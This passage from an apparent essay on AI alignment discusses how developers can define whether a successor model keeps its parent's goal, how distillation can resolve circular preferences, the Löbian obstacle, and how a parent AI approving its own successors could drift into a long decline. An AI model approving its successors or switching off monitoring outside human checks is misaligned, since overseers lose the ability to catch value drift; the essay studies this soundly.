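Developers can still define "the successor keeps the goal" for systems like these, but they have to choose a standard. They could require the successor to make the same choice as its parent in, say, 95% of a fixed set of comparisons. This test is exact and easy to run, but it covers only the comparisons in the set and counts an improved judgement against the successor. Another option is a written description of good conduct, such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. A successor could then be better than its parent by the same standard,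 though people or other models would have to judge what the document requires in each new case. Developers can also require a single property, such as never switching off monitoring, but this leaves out most of what they care about.

Agreement with the parent is a particularly odd aim when the parent's preferences are circular. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can make the student's values more coherent than its teacher's. Suppose the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the student has a consistent ranking. The student must reverse at least one of the teacher's three choices, and those choices don't determine which reversal would count as keeping the goal.

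Without a definite G, the parent has no statement "if b, then G" to prove, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in its original form. Sinick's objection succeeds to that extent. But the 2013 agent could at least be certain that its successor had the same goal, and only failed to establish that the successor's conclusions would be true. Someone who approves a learned successor has to worry about both its goal and its conclusions. The people downstream of the reservoir still need to know whether the new controller will flood the valley, and the old controller's lack of a clear goal doesn't make that easier to determine.

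Vague goals cause the least trouble when people set the standard, because the parent's own preferences then matter little. They matter more if the parent approves the changes. A parent with the circular preferences above would replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, regarding each change as an improvement but finishing where it began. If each replacement also did slight damage, too small to alter any of the comparisons, the parent could approve every step of a long decline. A fixed outside score would reveal the decline, provided it measured what was being lost.
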